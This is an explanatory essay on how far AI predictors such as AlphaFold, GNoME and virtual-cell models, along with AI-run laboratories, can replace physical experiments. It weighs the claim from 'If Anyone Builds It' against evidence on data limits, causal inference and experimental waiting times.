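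The decisive test of AlphaFold 2 came in 2020 at CASP, a competition in which modellers predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Protein structure predictions to atomic accuracy with AlphaFold* (Jumper and Hassabis, 2022) reports that the assessors judged almost two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions competitive with experiment. Jumper and colleagues then tested the model on 3,144 newer structures with no close relative in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

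Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the public database of predictions now covers more than 214 million sequences, most of them for proteins that no one will ever measure. That is about 2,000 predictions for every protein whose structure had been measured, by Jumper and colleagues' count.

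AlphaFold is less accurate when data are scarce. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of chain. In 2024 the crystallographer Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with raw X-ray data and found that even some very high-confidence predictions had parts in the wrong place. The typical prediction differed from the measured structure by about 1 ångström, compared with 0.6 between two measurements of the same protein in different crystals. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses that speed up measurement but don't replace it.

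### Binding, motion and mutations

Most people who want a protein's shape need it for a further purpose, such as finding a drug that binds to it. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. On a standard set of 428 recently measured pairs of a protein and a small molecule, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 per cent of the time, well ahead of conventional docking software.

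Later tests suggest that much of this success depends on resemblance to known cases. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on about 2,600 measured pairs from after the models' training cutoff. Accuracy fell steeply as the pairs became less like those in the training data. The same year, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They swapped the amino acids that hold the ATP in place for glycine, the smallest amino acid. The models still put the ATP in the same pocket, though almost nothing was left to hold it there, which suggests they had not learned the physics of attraction.

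Predicting how proteins move is harder still. Some proteins switch between two different folds, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of predicted structures with different versions of AlphaFold. They found the second fold for about 35 per cent of the proteins whose two folds were probably both in the training data, and for one of seven switching proteins outside it.

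The same limit appeared in 2022, when Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold 2 proteins with mutations known to destroy their fold, and it returned nearly normal structures. Jumper and colleagues' description of the system explains why. They trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, and a protein that fails to fold rarely gets into that archive because it seldom forms a crystal.

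Researchers have addressed each problem by training models on a different kind of data. AlphaMissense, a 2023 descendant of AlphaFold, predicts whether a mutation is harmful, partly by learning which mutations are common in healthy people and other primates. It classified 89 per cent of the 71 million possible single changes in human proteins as likely harmful or likely harmless, using thresholds chosen to make about 90 per cent of its classifications correct. BioEmu, a 2025 Microsoft model, predicts the range of shapes a protein takes up. It learned from known structures, long physical simulations and about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability.

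### Two readings of AlphaFold's success

Yudkowsky rightly points out that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and that they ask this less often since AlphaFold 2. The critics assumed that predicting a protein's structure required simulating the physics, which Jumper and colleagues also call intractable for proteins of even moderate size. They had no proof that a model couldn't learn a shortcut, and AlphaFold 2 learned one.

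The opposite reading is that the problem was solved because the experiments had already been done. Jumper and Hassabis themselves credit "decades of work" on databases of sequences and structures.

Both readings are true, so it is more useful to ask how many of those experiments were necessary. AlphaFold's rivals in 2020 had access to the same public archive of measured structures but made errors nearly three times as large, so the archive held much information that nobody had yet extracted. Jumper and colleagues also extracted more from the archive without any new measurements. They used a trained network to predict about 350,000 further structures, kept the predictions it made with high confidence, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate.

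There is evidence that a fraction of the Protein Data Bank would have been enough to train AlphaFold 2. In 2024 Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues retrained an open copy of the model on random samples of its data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, the copy was nearly as accurate early in training as one that had the full set. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures around 1999. The comparison is rough, since biologists then had far fewer sequences to go with them, but it suggests that a much better learner could have solved structure prediction years sooner. It would still have needed thousands of measured structures. Nobody has come close to AlphaFold's accuracy from the laws of physics without using measured structures.

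### Materials

GNoME, the best-known predictor in materials science, learned mostly from density functional theory (DFT) calculations. Published by Google DeepMind in November 2023, it predicts a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. The team used GNoME to propose new crystals, checked the promising ones with further calculations, and added the results to the training data. They reported 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 were stable, meaning that no mixture of other known compounds had a lower calculated energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

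GNoME therefore reduces the number of calculations needed, but its predictions have the same errors as those calculations. A chemist also can't tell from a low energy how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium.

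A companion article described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make predicted compounds, and reported 41 successes from 58 targets in 17 days. Early in 2024 a group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The software that interpreted the measurements had often fitted them badly. More seriously, the predicted crystals had two metals in a regular alternating pattern, but in about two-thirds of the claimed successes the metals had probably mixed at random, which made the product a compound that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the laboratory had shown what automated synthesis could do.

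Disorder was a problem again in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties, and its designers requested one with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made the suggested compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen and measured 169 gigapascals, which was respectably close. Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the product was the disordered form of a compound known since 1972, which had been in MatterGen's training data.

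Calculated data are now plentiful. Meta has released more than 100 million density functional calculations. Measured data on whether a compound forms, and how well it performs, are much scarcer, and most failed attempts go unpublished. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the leaders of GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to build automated laboratories that will produce such data. There is no confirmed example of a room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure, so a model trained to predict one would have to extrapolate far beyond its data.

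### Virtual cells

Biologists hope to do for whole cells what AlphaFold did for proteins, by building a virtual cell that would predict how any type of cell responds to any change. In Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026), Eric Xing, a computer scientist who co-founded a company in this field, hopes that doctors will one day try out drugs on a virtual copy of a patient's own cells. In the same article, the cancer biologist Andrea Califano warns about exaggerated promises.

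In the usual, narrower test, researchers turn one gene up or down in a living cell, measure how active all the other genes become, and check whether a model can predict the result. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. It used measurements of leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

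The simplest serious competitor adds the two separate effects together. If *y*₀ is a gene's normal activity on a logarithmic scale, and *y*_A and *y*_B are its activities after turning up gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for both together is

*y*_A + *y*_B − *y*₀.

All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this sum. Adding effects can't predict interactions, such as two genes that do far more together than apart, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the deep models could predict them. None did better than a method that always predicts no change. For genes not altered in the training data, none consistently did better than predicting the average response.

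The only method that won consistently in that last test was a simple linear model first trained on experiments that altered genes in a different cell line. Training first on atlases of millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. The atlases contain only observations, and their size did not make up for the lack of data on interventions.

The study covered only four datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that deep models do better in newer comparisons that use other measures of success, and considers it undecided whether they are as weak as the study suggests. The results depend heavily on the measure. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three simple baselines, on cells from blood donors the models had not seen. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was above 0.9 for every model,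 but only about a third of the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. A biologist who wants to know which genes a drug affects would therefore learn much less from these models than the correlation suggests.

In the same study, accuracy declined with distance from the training data. For pairs of altered genes, Mao and colleagues counted how often the models got the direction of change wrong in the genes that responded most strongly. Guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The models' error rate was about 23 per cent when both altered genes had appeared in the training data, alone or in other pairs. It was 29 per cent when one had appeared and 36 per cent when neither had.

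### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Since 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has run an annual competition like the one that made AlphaFold famous. For the first, it altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), teams received the results for 150 genes, the leaderboard used another 50, and the final ranking used the remaining 100. More than 1,200 teams took part. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines", and that almost all did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The winning team fed ordinary statistics, such as each gene's average activity, into its neural network because the network alone did not reliably beat them.

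The 2026 contest was closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many important cells, such as rare types and diseased cells that won't grow in a dish, are difficult or impossible to experiment on. Teams therefore had to predict how turning down genes would affect cell lines they had seen only in their undisturbed state. They could use any data from other cells.

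The top teams in Arc's virtual cell competition relied heavily on data from past experiments. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), other researchers had already reduced the activity of 277 of the 300 test genes in one well-studied cell line and 298 in two others. The top five teams all started with those measured responses and adjusted them to suit the new cells. Illumina, a sequencing company, had the most new measurements and won with a score of 0.44, which it credits to its own new atlas of gene changes in more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers with no laboratory came second, at 0.33, ahead of companies with private data, by cleaning up and combining 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

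The models made the adjustments poorly. When scientists turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten models that did best on the validation data predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, which is far too high. Turning down a gene typically changed the activity of a few dozen genes significantly, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that current models add little to what a measurement in another cell line already shows.

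Better measurements may help as much as more of them. Researchers count a cell's RNA molecules to see how active each gene is, and a larger model cannot recover molecules that the instrument missed. The company Cellular Intelligence said in November 2026, when announcing a journal article by its scientists, that many current techniques detect fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules.

A model can be useful even when it is far from accurate. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. The company's *CellGemma* claims that the model captures nearly 50 per cent more biological signal than a simple average. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives the underlying figures in *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026): the model captures about 49 per cent of the recoverable signal,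 and so misses about half, while the average captures 33 per cent.

DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania nevertheless used it to look for drugs that would make thyroid tumour cells visible to engineered immune cells. The model ran more than a million virtual trials, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, and the researchers used the results to choose five compounds to test in the laboratory. One raised the level of the target protein in all three cell lines tested and helped the immune cells kill the tumour cells in two of them. The other four worked only in some of the lines.

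### Medicines in human trials

About 90 per cent of drugs that enter human trials fail, as the Arc Institute notes. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied trial results for drugs that AI had helped to discover. In phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a few dozen people, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the industry's average. In phase II, which tests whether the drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the industry's average. With only ten trials, the true rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent.

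If the pattern is real, a natural explanation is that companies have already measured many thousands of other molecules for the chemistry that determines whether a new one dissolves, survives the liver and avoids common kinds of poisoning. But often nobody has tested in people whether blocking a certain protein relieves a disease.

Individual drugs fit this explanation fairly well. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda whose design relied heavily on physical simulation, succeeded in two large phase III trials in 2025. It blocks the protein TYK2, and an earlier drug had already shown that this relieves psoriasis. Recursion's REC-994, which the company chose using images of cells, proved safe in a trial of 62 patients with a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain. Recursion abandoned it in 2025 when longer follow-up failed to confirm a benefit.

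The most encouraging case for AI is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The margins of error overlap, so a larger trial is needed to determine how much of the difference is due to the drug.

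### When a prediction can stand in for a test

Whether to trust a prediction depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the prediction is wrong, *H* the cost of acting on it in that case, and *C* the cost of the test, including the delay. If the test would settle the matter, it makes sense to skip it when

*q* × *H* < *C*.

Suppose a chemist wants a protein's shape in order to plan some experiments. Measuring the shape would cost $100,000. A predicted shape has a one-in-ten chance of being badly wrong, which would waste $20,000 of work. The expected loss from using the prediction is $2,000, so the chemist should use it. Now suppose a predictor gives a new drug a 1 per cent chance of a serious side effect that would do $50 billion of harm across millions of patients. The expected loss is $500 million, more than most trials cost, even though a prediction that the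 drug is safe would be only a tenth as likely to be wrong as the chemist's.

The value of *q* has to come from cases about as unfamiliar as the one in question. AlphaFold's record on ordinary proteins is a poor guide to how it will do on a protein that switches folds. Measuring *q* also takes experiments. If a predictor makes no errors in *n* tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), so showing that it is wrong less than once in a thousand times takes some 3,000 tests. A superintelligence might need fewer if it could prove from known laws that its method was sound, which it could do for some calculations but probably not for predicting how a liver behaves.

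Errors matter more in a search through many candidates. Suppose that 10 of a million compounds would work, and that a predictor identifies all ten but also wrongly selects one in a thousand of the rest. It will select about 1,010 compounds, 99 per cent of which are useless. These compounds could not safely go straight to patients, but testing them all in the laboratory would find the ten with about a thousandth of the experiments needed to test the full million.

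## How many experiments remain and how long they take

The number of remaining experiments depends partly on what people want to know. Existing records are often enough to show which things occur together, but they are much less useful for finding out what causes what.

### Why some questions need an intervention

Suppose a biologist examines many cells and records whether two genes, A and B, are active in each one. Both genes are active in 40 per cent of the cells and inactive in another 40 per cent. Only A is active in 10 per cent, and only B in the remaining 10 per cent.

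A might control B, with A active half the time and B matching it in 80 per cent of cells. Or B might control A, with the same numbers but the roles reversed. Both explanations predict the same four percentages, so recording more cells can't show which is right.

The biologist can choose between them by forcing A to be active in every cell. If A controls B, then B will be active in 80 per cent of them. If B controls A, then B will stay at 50 per cent, because forcing A has no effect on it. A hundred cells would normally be enough to tell. (B would also stay at 50 per cent if a third gene controlled both, and forcing B as well would reveal that.)

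Mistakes about causes can be deadly. In the 1980s, many studies found less lung cancer among people who consumed more beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. A Finnish trial then gave beta-carotene pills to a randomly chosen half of 29,133 male smokers. In 1994 the researchers reported 18 per cent more lung cancers among the men who took the pills than among those who didn't.

Records can sometimes reveal causes without an intervention. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. If flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated among cars in general but correlated among cars that won't start, this suggests that both are causes of the failure and not effects of it.

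Because children inherit genes almost at random from their parents, comparing people with different genes can also work something like an experiment. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a gene variant that raises HDL, and found that carriers had no fewer heart attacks than other people. Pfizer had already tested an HDL-raising drug in a trial of about 15,000 patients, which it stopped in 2006 because more people were dying in the group that took the drug. A superintelligence would probably find many more of these natural experiments in existing data, but it could only use the ones that happened to occur.

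### Causes among many variables

The number of interventions can be surprisingly small. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, considered how to find every causal link among *N* variables. An experimenter who randomizes one variable at a time may need *N* − 1 experiments. One who can randomize any number at once never needs more than

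log₂(*N*) + 1,

with the logarithm rounded down to a whole number.

With eight variables, the method gives each one a different three-digit binary label, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes one and leaves the other alone.

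If the second variable responds, after controlling for the other variables, then the first influences it. If it does not respond, either there is no link or the second influences the first, which this round would not reveal because randomizing the first variable cuts it off from its usual causes. A final round of observation, with nothing randomized, distinguishes these two cases. The method takes four rounds instead of seven. For 20,000 variables, roughly the number of human genes, it takes 15 instead of 19,999.

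The result assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the sample is unbiased. It also assumes enough data to make chance errors negligible, so a single experiment might involve millions of cells. The most unrealistic assumption for biology is that the experimenter can set any number of variables at once. Setting half of a cell's genes at random would kill it. If each experiment can set at most eight genes, the scheme that Eberhardt and colleagues describe takes 6,249 experiments.

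Unmeasured causes may also greatly increase the number of experiments needed. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) puts it at *N* interventions, or 20,000 for the genes, although Eberhardt and colleagues had conjectured that about 2 log₂(*N*), or 29, would be enough. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) calls feedback "more the norm rather than the exception" and offers an efficient method for systems that have it, but only if there are no hidden common causes.

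But these are worst cases for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the links. An AI that had read all of biology would already know many of them.

### Choosing the next experiment

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that when the only aim is to learn, the best experiment is the one expected to provide the most information (*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*).

To apply the rule, an experimenter needs a measure of uncertainty. If the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

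*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 20 bits for 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses, and zero once one of them is certain. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines the expected information gain as the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. A reliable yes-or-no test has an expected gain of one bit if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the chance of a yes is 1 per cent.

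Identifying the correct one of about a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 yes-or-no tests, even if every result is correct. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, a test provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 38 tests.

Careful design is necessary to get close to that minimum. If an experimenter repeats each of the 20 original tests 11 times and accepts the majority result for each, the 220 tests give a better than 99 per cent chance that all 20 answers are right. An experimenter who chose each test based on the previous results could be equally confident after not many more than 38 tests.

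But the minimum assumes that some test divides the hypotheses in half. If one of a million compounds works, and the only way to find it is to try them one at a time, the first trial gains about 0.00002 bits and the search takes half a million trials on average. Calculating the expected gain also requires a model of how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. If the model is wrong, the choice of experiment may be poor.

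In practice the savings have been useful but modest. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories in which machine learning selects the experiments and robots perform them. The median selection method was six times as fast as the strategy it was compared with. The advantage tended to be larger with more ingredients or settings to vary.

The time required also depends on whether the tests can run at the same time. If each of the 20 tests takes a week and has to wait for the previous result, the search takes 20 weeks. But the experimenter could number the hypotheses in binary and use each test to find one digit of the correct hypothesis's number. No test depends on another's result, so with 20 sets of apparatus the search takes one week. *CO-BED* (2023) describes how to choose a batch of experiments by maximizing the information they provide together.

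Experimenters often can't design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. Chemists must find a way to make a compound before anyone can give it to mice, and the dose for the mice affects the dose for people. These steps add to a project's serial time, the part that more parallel work can't shorten.

### When only the thinking gets faster

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments, and suppose that thinking becomes *s* times faster while the experiments stay the same. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

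1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the shopping trip from If Anyone Builds It, the hour in the shop represents the experiments, so *f* is ⅓. Setting *s* to 10 gives the factor of 2.5, and even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster.

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. If it becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes six years and a day and a half. Making thinking a million times faster saves only about another day and a half. To finish in one year, the AI would have to cut the waiting to a sixth.

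The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the six years as fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept. The formula gives a pessimistic result only if the value chosen for *f* is pessimistic.

### Substitutes for slow experiments

*If Anyone Builds It* lists six ways to replace waiting with thinking. Each has worked in some cases and would fail in others.

The most attractive option is to find the answer in old data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles said fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's syndrome, which turns the fingers cold and white. Hardly anyone had connected the two. A small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with the more common form of the condition. However, the same kind of search in the 1980s would also have suggested giving beta-carotene to smokers, and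 trials in the 1990s found that beta-carotene supplements increased their risk of lung cancer.

An AI could also look for a faster test. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis divides about once a day, so growing it from a patient's sample takes weeks. Since about 2010, doctors have had a DNA test that detects it in about two hours, though it misses some infections. But a fast test can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A trial that counted deaths found 63 among 755 patients taking one of two such drugs, and 26 among 743 taking a placebo. People often need to run the slow test at least once to learn whether they can trust the fast one.

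Many weak tests can sometimes replace a strong one. Between 1959 and 1988, doctors carried out 33 trials of a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, most too small to be convincing. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the results in order of date and found that the benefit had already been clear in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. This strongly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since better reasoning could have settled the matter 15 years earlier.

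It works only if the tests don't all share the same fault. In October 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one used AI to plan 384 experiments in search of a new reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, nearly all of them contained the same two ingredients, which turned out to be incompatible. Neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen this. One experiment happened to leave out the ingredient causing the problem, and it worked. After the chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient and changed other conditions, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, then six of the last seven.

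Another approach is to test several things at once and separate the effects afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that engineers already fit as many experiments as possible into a space probe, because launching another costs so much. The Finnish trial of beta-carotene also tested vitamin E. Some men took one, some the other, some both and some neither, so the researchers could measure each effect separately. An American trial of 18,314 people gave beta-carotene and vitamin A together or not at all. It found 28 per cent more lung cancers among those who took them, but no analysis of that trial alone could show which of the two was responsible.

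Better apparatus can also save time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny flowing droplets. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and used the results to adjust the recipe as it went. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals from a fast-thinking AI. Nobody has built such a bacterium. It would remove the delays caused by human technicians, but even *E. coli*, a fast-growing bacterium, needs about 20 minutes to divide.

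The last suggestion is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, about 38 millionths of a second a day, and switched it on. *If Anyone Builds It* describes this slightly differently, saying that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The example still supports the website's argument, because the engineers didn't have to settle the question before the launch.

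Doctors treating a stroke can't hedge in this way. Most strokes come from a blocked blood vessel, and a clot-dissolving drug may save the patient, but it may kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. No treatment is right for both, so doctors scan the brain first. A design that covers ten hypotheses also doesn't help if the true one isn't among them.

### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA, as an example of clever people removing one bottleneck after another. They say it was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years.

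According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, the Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, two and a half years early, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars instead of the expected $3 billion.

The claim about the final two years is wrong, because the great burst of sequencing came in the fifteen months or so before June 2000. *Research Goals*, from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which helped run the project, dates the rough draft to that month and the published working draft to February 2001. According to NHGRI's *2003*, scientists spent the remaining time turning the draft into a finished sequence with no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

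That burst supports the general argument. New machines and methods made reading DNA far faster, and Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) partly credits the early finish to a deliberate focus on developing technology. But the planners had counted on better technology from the start, and the project still took twelve and a half of its planned fifteen years.

Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can cut the genome into pieces and read them all at the same time, without waiting for an organism to age or fall ill. Even so, they could not read the most difficult parts until they had new instruments. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* says that the 2003 sequence covered just over 90 per cent of the genome, as much as the technology of the time allowed. Scientists published the first complete sequence in 2022, using machines that could read much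 longer stretches of DNA.

### Laboratories run by AI

The most detailed results so far come from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs a robotic laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to the laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up bacteria in place of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

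The robots tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months, or about 36,000 including further tests. The best mixture produced a fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

People chose the problem, wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the materials, and changed several solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. The largest improvement came in the fourth round. By then the researchers had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the article describing the record it was trying to beat, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from that article instead of remaking the earlier recipe with their own materials.

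*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, considers the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Jewett's group had tested 1,231 mixtures, about a twenty-fourth as many as were tested with GPT-5. GPT-5's success is therefore mainly evidence that AI and robots can do more experiments, and only weak evidence that AI can manage with fewer. One good sign that it can manage with fewer is that, before it had seen Jewett's article, GPT-5 suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper, related ones, a change central to his group's success.

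The timing is more encouraging for optimists. Each mixture usually had to stand for 20 hours at 30 °C, so six rounds in sequence needed only about five days of incubation. The project took six months, most of it spent on tasks and delays such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and improving procedures. Better planning or more robots could have shortened much of that time.

It is unclear how widely the recipe applies to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard test showed clear amounts of only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and says the laboratory work still needed experienced operators.

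Other laboratories divide the work similarly. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument. AutoDNA used 11,382 machine operations to store data in DNA and read them back without error. People still restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an AI system called AutoLabs to write instructions for its robot. The laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* says that automation allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as working by hand, but that scientists and engineers can spend weeks setting up an automated experiment. AutoLabs should shorten this setup, but R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot fully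 carried out only two of the five test experiments.

AI systems are already producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a Swedish system that produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids for the robots to test. pln-pskov.ru's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию* reports that the AI in the Google and Molecule.one project planned the 384 experiments in half an hour, while the whole project took a month.

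Some laboratories already work very fast. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although a graduate student may still have to get up at night when a rack jams. Recursion can perform up to 2.2 million experiments on cells in a week, but it still had to wait for long-term results from patients before it dropped its drug candidate REC-994.

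Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for science, argues in the same article that Nobel-level discoveries are mostly limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Swanson's fish oil discovery and Lau's work on heart-attack trials both support it, because neither needed a faster laboratory.

### What sets the waiting time

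Some experiments are slow because a chemical reaction takes time, and heat can often speed it up. Many reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. Drug companies use this when they test how long a medicine keeps, storing it at 40 °C for six months as well as at 25 °C for a year or more. Regulators accept the warmer test as early evidence, but they still want the slower one, because heat can cause reactions that would not happen on a shelf.

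Experiments that require growing cells have to wait for the cells to divide. Growing a billion cells from one requires 30 doublings, which take ten hours for *E. coli* at its fastest and about a month for human cells that divide once a day. An experimenter can start with more cells or choose a faster-growing species, but a result from bacteria may not apply to people.

Experiments on ageing take even longer. A mouse lives for two or three years, so a drug that lengthens its life takes about that long to test. Researchers can shorten human trials by decades if they start with volunteers who are already old. One proposed American trial would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years to see who develops diseases of old age. A trial like that could not show what happens to people who take the drug from the age of 30. A blood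 test that measured ageing might give an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to follow people for long enough to check that the test predicts their health.

For rare events, size can make up for time. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, though nobody has ever seen it happen. If *n* protons have an average lifetime of τ years, the expected number of decays in *t* years is

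*nt*/τ,

as long as *t* is much shorter than τ. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan watches about 7.5 × 10³³ protons in a tank of water. If the average lifetime were 10³⁵ years, one of them would decay about every 13 years. Japan is building a detector with more than eight times as much usable water, which would reduce the average wait to about a year and a half. But digging the cavern and installing the equipment takes most of a decade. A superintelligence might organise the work better, though it would still have to move the rock.

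Ethics and regulation cause delays that people could in principle remove. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, counts such rules among the limits on even a very powerful AI. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how much of the usual delay is avoidable. Scientists settled its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the company overlapped steps that normally follow one another.

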